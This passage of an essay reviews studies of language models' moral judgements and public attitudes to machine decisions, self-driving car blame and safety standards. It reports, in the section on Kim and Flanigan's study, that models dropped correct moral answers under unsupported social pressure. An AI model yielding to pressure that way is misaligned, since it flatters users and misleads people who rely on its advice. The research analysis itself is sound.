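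On this view, a model that reproduces the Moral Machine's results has matched what the website's visitors preferred on average. To conclude that the model chooses well, we would also have to assume that the visitors were right. LaCroix worries that people will forget this assumption, and that a company will sell a car as "ethical" because it scored well on trolley cases.

Some philosophers deny that there are any moral facts, and might reply that social acceptability is the best anyone could measure. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring ethics itself. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni go further, arguing that an ethics benchmark is impossible. If there are no moral facts, there is nothing to score against, and researchers who assume they exist take a disputed theory for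 granted. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even agreement on the right answers would not help enough, because no test can cover all the rare situations in which a mistake would do serious harm. They would rather talk about a system's values, which raises the question of whose values they are.

The argument shows that a high score does not prove good judgement, but the claim of impossibility goes too far. Some moral questions are not dilemmas, and a model that recommended framing an innocent man would fail a worthwhile test whether or not moral facts exist. Rare situations are a problem for any test, but a driving test that leaves out most emergencies still keeps some bad drivers off the road.

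### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers can also test a model's consistency without deciding which answer is right. Suppose someone asks a model "Should I report my colleague?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" If it answers "no" both times, the answers contradict each other.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting, and this omission bias was stronger than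 in people. A second study with 490 participants found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not have, so rephrasing a question could reverse the models' advice.

The second bias is more serious because no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question asks about reporting or keeping quiet. Many moral theories do distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, so calling a preference for inaction a bias comes close to assuming which answer is correct.

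Moral Machine tests have a similar problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

A bias toward the first option can make a model look more human. Suppose a model picks the first option in half of its choices and spares the young in the other half. If the young are equally likely to be listed first or second, it will spare them 75% of the time. That gives an AMCE (the measure used for the Moral Machine) of 0.50, almost exactly the human figure of 0.49, even though half of the model's choices depend only on the order of the options.

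Pressure from the user should not change a model's moral answer unless it comes with a reason. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, collected 972,000 responses from nine models after telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, strong pressure made the models correct 40% of their wrong answers and abandon 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on moral questions.

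This conclusion does need an answer key, and theirs looks unsuitable. Before any pressure, the models agreed with it on 50.3% of two-option moral questions, about the rate expected by chance. In both conditions, the pressure opposed the model's first answer. If the key was unrelated to those answers, it divided the questions more or less at random, and we would expect equal rates even from a model with excellent judgement.

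On average, models changed more than a third of their moral answers because of an unsupported claim about what others thought, but they varied widely. GPT-4o changed 13% of the answers that had matched the key, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed 68%. No people took the test, so it does not show whether a person would change more or fewer answers than GPT-4o.

These tests are better at finding faults than at showing that a model has good judgement, because a model that always recommended the cruellest option, regardless of phrasing, would pass all of them.

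### Closer to people or further away?

Researchers can also measure how often models agree with people without knowing the right answers, though agreement does not show that a model is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations of models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families. They ranged from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Most judged 10,000 crash scenarios, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000.

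Takemoto calculated each model's nine AMCEs and their distance from the nine human AMCEs. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For example, with only two attributes, human values of 0.5 and 0.6 and model values of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Larger models' judgments were closer to people's. On average, a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance between models. Reasoning models were also closer, especially among smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models were released in 2024 or 2025, so a trend would be hard to detect. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates because their makers do not publish them.

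Takemoto describes a shorter distance as better "moral judgment", which is the step LaCroix warns against. A model that ignored age, as the German code requires of cars, would have an AMCE of 0 for age, and so would be further from the website's visitors than a model that strongly favoured the young.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a trend in the opposite direction. He used the moral foundations theory of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. He asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. An earlier study had put the same descriptions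 to a representative sample of Americans.

The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Kirgis calls his results preliminary. He had only one human sample, and he inferred the trend from a chart that compresses the ratings into two dimensions.

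Both findings can be right, as the invented figures below show.

| | People | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMCE for saving more lives | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrongness of joking about one's employer (0 to 4) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The small model can't follow long crash scenarios and chooses almost at random, so its answers are far from people's. The large model follows the scenarios and usually chooses to save more lives, but it gives disloyalty very little weight. It is therefore closer to people than the small model on the first measure and further away on the second. Crash scenarios hardly involve loyalty, so a model could give loyalty no weight without affecting its Moral Machine result.

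The two studies also used different people. The Moral Machine's volunteers tended to be young graduates, while Kirgis used a cross-section of Americans. A model that came to resemble a young graduate might well move towards the first group and away from the second, though neither study tested this explanation. Anyone who says that models are becoming "more human" should therefore specify which group of people they are comparing them with.

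### What people say and what they do

The human answers in these studies are also only what people say they would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 Belgian students what appeared to be a real dilemma. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students only read about the situation.

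Of the students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who imagined the situation. All the students had answered ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one to save several. Their answers predicted who would press the imaginary button but did not significantly predict who pressed the real one. However, students who had been more willing to sacrifice one for several reported less doubt and discomfort about the real decision.

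This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A preference for saving the greater number was linked to 2.14 times the odds of pressing the imaginary button and 1.35 times the odds of pressing the real one. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the real button runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the link could have been just as strong for the real button. On average, the students also put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, although most felt very uncomfortable.

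In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. Unlike in the mouse experiment, participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas predicted what they did. What people say about trolley cases therefore seems to be some guide to their behaviour, at least when the victims are human, but the mouse experiment is a good reason not to assume that the percentages will match.

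Language models can also choose differently depending on how they are asked. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave 11 models written versions of an experiment in which participants could spend money to weaken electric shocks to somebody else and keep whatever was left. The models kept £0.36 on average when asked once what they would do, but £7.28 when asked to decide trial by trial. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14, though two of the Qwen models never kept anything.

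When the text also described the victim's hand moving after each shock, the average amount kept fell to £4.86. People in the original experiment had instead kept more money as the situation became more real. But the comparison is loose, because those people did not take the written test. Zhang and colleagues also changed the question, asking how much the model would spend on this trial instead of what it would choose to do, and models are sensitive to wording. The models also had no money to lose and no victim to hurt. The experiment shows that a model's answer to one written version of the dilemma is a poor predictor of its answer to another, but it did not test what a model would do if its choices had real effects.

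### Reasons and advice

Another approach is to compare reasons instead of verdicts. MoReBench is a collection of moral dilemmas with philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis should cover. Models' answers covered a disappointingly small share of these points. Zhu and Lazar (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026) thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written ordinary answers, so they asked the models to write checklists too.

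| Model | Score for ordinary answers | Score for checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Across 100 cases, more than twice as many points appeared only in the checklists of 11 leading models as appeared only in the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier results suggested.

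The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, wrote checklists almost as good as Gemini's. It seems more likely that listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning than that Llama reasons nearly as well as one of the best models. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home may know every consideration and still not know what to do. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer, and the gap between leading and small models was much wider for ordinary answers.

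Other researchers have asked people whose moral views are better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly. Dillion and colleagues, whose 2025 study Zhu and Lazar cite, compared GPT-4o's advice with that in The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice slightly higher.

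These ratings measure how good advice seems to readers, who may reward clear and sympathetic writing or advice they already agree with, such as permission to miss a brother's wedding. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an attempt to reduce the effect of style, in which researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies before asking it for advice. Participants then judged which advice was more useful. This comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't measure whether the advice is right, and an ethicist sometimes has to tell people things they would rather not hear.

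High ratings suggest that people might follow a model's advice. Earlier research found that ChatGPT's advice could influence people's moral judgements without their realising it, so a persuasive model that gives bad advice could do more harm than a less persuasive one.

### How quickly the results go out of date

Most of these studies tested models that few people would now choose.

| Study | Models tested | Human comparison |
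|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Evaluations written by people |
| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3, among others | Samples of 285 and 490 |
| Kirgis | 21, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Representative American sample |
| Takemoto | 75 configurations, including DeepSeek V3.2 | Moral Machine visitors |
| Kim and Flanigan | Nine, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | None |
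| Zhang and colleagues | 11, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Results of an earlier experiment |
| Zhu and Lazar | 17, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Philosophers' checklists |

Zhu and Lazar tested the most recent models in these studies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. The older results are still evidence of what can go wrong, and the tests can be repeated, but current models may not have the same biases.

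A model's answers can change a great deal between releases. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) posed the trolley and footbridge cases 1,000 times each to versions of GPT-4o and o1-mini dated five weeks apart. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing the man. The o1-mini model, built to reason before answering, recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. It refused to answer the footbridge question in another 33.1% of attempts.

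Whether o1-mini's answers were closer than GPT-4o's to human judgments depends on which people they are compared with. In both cases, o1-mini's answers were closer to the averages in the 42-country study. GPT-4o's answers supported sacrificing the one person less than those of the philosophers polled in 2020 in both cases, while o1-mini's supported it more.

Pfeffer and colleagues used only one wording for each case, which included the dilemma's name. The models may therefore have drawn on what philosophers have written about these cases, and they might have answered differently if given an unfamiliar dilemma with the same structure.

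## Do people judge machines more harshly, and should policy follow them?

People's opinions of machines depend heavily on what they are asked. Most people object to machines making life-and-death decisions. But when a car and its driver both fail to prevent a death, people tend to blame the driver more. A government that wanted to base policy on public opinion would therefore have to choose between these judgments.

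### Letting a machine decide

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make various decisions. Each participant read about either a person or a machine and answered on a scale from 1 to 5. About 240 people took part in each study below. In the surgery cases, a child will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him.

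| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants rated the machine lower even when the child recovered, so they were not just assuming it would choose badly. Bigman and Gray attribute part of the gap to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. But when they gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people did not find it significantly more acceptable.

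Other changes made more difference. When 100 people could choose who decided about the surgery, 64 wanted a doctor advised by the computer, 32 wanted the doctor alone and four wanted the computer alone. In another study, 7% chose the computer when it and the doctor both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%.

Preferring the doctor when the success rates are equal leads to no extra failures, so the 7% is weak evidence of prejudice. The 28% who still chose him when the computer did better are harder to defend, because they accepted 20 more failures in every 100 decisions. But when participants read about only one decision-maker, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no significant difference to how acceptable they found either the doctor or the computer. People seem to credit a machine for performing better mainly when they can compare its record with the human's.

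### Who gets the blame

Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, asked 316 people about a version of the trolley problem in which either a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train, killing one person to save four. Participants blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. They expected the robot to divert it, and blamed the robot more than the man for letting the four people die. A study that asked about only one of these choices would have given a misleading idea of how people judge robots.

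People may also excuse humans for reasons they do not apply to machines. In *AI in the Sky*, a later study by Malle's group, more than 80% of the participants who were willing to judge a machine's decision thought a missile strike should go ahead, whether a human pilot or a machine was deciding. They still blamed humans and machines differently. The researchers attribute this to people less readily seeing a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its actions.

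Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave participants stories about cars in which one driver steers and another is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the second driver wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

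In other stories, the first driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, but participants blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows the average difference on a 100-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several kinds of shared control | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 |
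| 3. Choice between killing one and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper reports | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Same reports, representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

(The first three studies combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death.)

The difference was always in the same direction, but in the largest and most representative study it was only 2.6 points. Awad and Levine predict that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers after such crashes. Such a small difference gives that prediction little support, though lawyers' arguments may widen it in real trials.

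Participants in the second study also judged the machine less harshly when a person was involved in the driving. They rated it 75.6 when it drove alone and failed to avoid the pedestrian, 59.5 when it drove and a human was supposed to monitor it, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human driver. The crashes that killed the Tesla driver in 2016 and Elaine Herzberg in 2018 both resembled the second arrangement, and much of the early press coverage focused on what the humans had been doing.

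Three of the researchers, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, had earlier worried about the opposite reaction. Their 2017 paper, *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, listed public overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles to driverless cars. Both concerns can be reasonable, because a fatal crash could frighten people away from driverless cars even as they blame the person at the wheel for that death.

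### Trust after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whose future predictions would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

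Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included guessing someone's weight from a photograph and predicting which songs would be popular. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

These results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not first watched the algorithm make mistakes. A wrong guess about a song also matters much less than a wrong decision about surgery. Together, the experiments suggest that people may trust a machine with a routine task at first, but quickly lose that trust when they see it fail. This is a problem for driverless cars, because their failures make the news while most of the crashes they avoid go unnoticed.

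### How safe a car must be before people will ride in it

Most of the experiments on blame asked people to judge strangers. People's opinions can change when they would be affected themselves. In the earlier surveys, for example, people approved of cars that sacrificed their passengers but did not want to buy one.

In *How safe is safe enough*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 Americans how much safer than average a driverless car, or a human driver for a company like Uber, would have to be before they would accept a ride. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. Participants who rated their own driving more highly tended to demand a safer car.

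Most drivers can be safer than average if a minority have a large share of the crashes, so these answers do not prove that people overrate themselves. In a second survey, 896 people estimated the percentage of drivers they were safer than, which avoids this problem. The median answer was 76%, so half of them put themselves in roughly the safest quarter.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves, using driving as one example. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers than the others did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they wanted from driverless cars. Across both groups, people wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

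Overconfidence therefore predicts high demands but may not cause them. The answers were also all hypothetical, and Shariff and colleagues warn that real customers could behave very differently. Waymo's mileage suggests that many people have since been willing to ride in its driverless cars.

### Britain's workshops

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops about the careful and competent driver, the minimum standard in Britain's draft rules. The consultants DG Cities and Reed Mobility brought together 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed how a car should behave in various situations.

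| Opinion of the careful and competent standard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable for judging automated vehicles | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Can apply to both humans and automated vehicles | 54.6% | 89.3% |

The sample was small and did not represent the country, so these figures show how opinions changed in the workshops, not how many Britons support the standard.

People accepted the standard for automated cars only once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Before that, some thought it meant the best 5% of drivers, while one thought it included half of all drivers. Most of those who drove thought that most people on the road already met it, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. One non-driver in Norfolk did not want the standard to depend on humans at all. Another in Leicester pointed out that we do not ban everyone from driving after one accident,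 and thought automated cars should be treated the same way.

Some participants may have approved of a stricter rule than the one the government is proposing, because the explanation that persuaded people presented the careful and competent driver as a "golden standard". The consultants recommend telling the public that only the very best drivers reach this standard. But courts expect it of every driver, and the government claims only that it is higher than the average driver's.

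Other British surveys also suggest that many people want automated vehicles to be safer than a careful and competent driver. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents would use a driverless vehicle that was as safe as such a driver, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer. Only 3.7% would use one that was slightly less safe. Opinium surveyed 2,050 British adults in March 2026 and found limited trust but no outright rejection. People in the West Midlands, where companies have tested automated vehicles, were more open to them. Familiarity may explain this, but a single survey cannot rule out other regional differences.

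### Reasons or mistakes

People might distrust machines for reasons that matter, such as having no control over them or having nobody to hold responsible for their mistakes. The distrust might also come from a false belief about how well people drive. Existing experiments only partly separate these explanations, but researchers could test each one.

If people object to a lack of control, giving them some should make them more willing to use an equally accurate machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes an experiment in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not necessarily much.

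Control is a less convincing explanation for the higher safety demands that Shariff and colleagues found. They asked some participants about a driverless car and others about a hired human driver, and a passenger steers neither. But a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down. Researchers could give some riders a button that makes the car drive more cautiously and see whether those riders accept a lower level of safety.

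To test whether answerability matters, researchers could describe equally safe cars to two groups and vary only what happens after a crash. One group would read that the manufacturer has to pay compensation and publish an explanation, and the other that it has to do neither. If the first group demanded less safety, a lack of answerability would explain some of the distrust. The test seems worth trying because some participants in the British workshops wanted to know what would happen after an accident. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, while 16 chose real-world safety results.

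If distrust comes from a factual mistake, correcting the mistake should reduce it. Shariff and colleagues' participants lowered their opinion of their own driving without lowering their demands on driverless cars. This counts against overconfidence in their own driving as the main cause of those demands, but it does not show that the demands were reasonable.

Another useful test would be to ask the same people about a machine twice, first on its own and then alongside a human doctor's record. People who reject the machine at first but choose it after seeing the comparison probably had no firm objection to machines making the decision. Those who still prefer a less successful doctor may believe that such decisions belong to people. More data would not change their minds, and a regulator should not treat that belief as ignorance.

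### When distrust delays a safer machine

The level of safety people demand before they will ride in a driverless car is a poor basis for deciding whether to license it. Nervous passengers can decline to ride, but refusing the licence stops everyone else from using the car. Pedestrians and cyclists have a stronger claim on the regulator because they cannot opt out. Their safety is a good reason to check that driverless cars do not put them at greater risk, but discomfort with machines does not justify keeping human drivers who would kill more pedestrians and cyclists.

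Even mistaken distrust affects how many lives a safer car will save. Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and driverless cars would halve the deaths on the miles they replace. If people used them for 10% of miles, the cars would save 50 lives a year. If delaying the launch by a year to set up independent certification would raise that share to 30%, the cars would save 150 lives a year once launched. Over two years, waiting would save 150 lives, compared with 100 for launching immediately.

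The answer changes if people learn to trust the cars by seeing them. If use would rise to 30% in the second year anyway, launching immediately would save 200 lives. Participants in the British workshops expected to want less proof once the cars were familiar, much as people now trust aeroplanes. A sensible regulator would therefore license a limited number of cars that meet the standard, and have independent auditors publish their results while the public gets used to them. It could also require manufacturers to pay for crashes and explain them, which would address a reasonable concern without keeping safer cars off the road.

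The Department for Transport has a good case for not raising its minimum standard just to win over doubters, because it expects a higher one to delay the cars and their benefits. Manufacturers can still exceed the minimum, and the DG Cities survey suggests that they would gain customers if they did. But the department should tell the public plainly what the standard means, because people who expect the cars to drive like the country's best drivers may feel deceived after the first serious crash.

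Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how strongly people react when something meant to protect them causes harm. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If failing and causing harm are equally bad, they chose nearly twice the risk. Promises that driverless cars will eliminate 90% or more of deaths could strengthen this reaction, because each death would look like a broken promise.

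Public opinion can also be too forgiving of machines. If people blame the driver whenever a driver and a car share control, manufacturers will have less reason to fix the car. Awad and Levine therefore want national safety rules for such cars, rather than standards set by jury decisions. They point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability when people were hurt inside their cars, because the blame went to the driver. Carmakers did not have to design cars that protected people in a crash until new laws required it.
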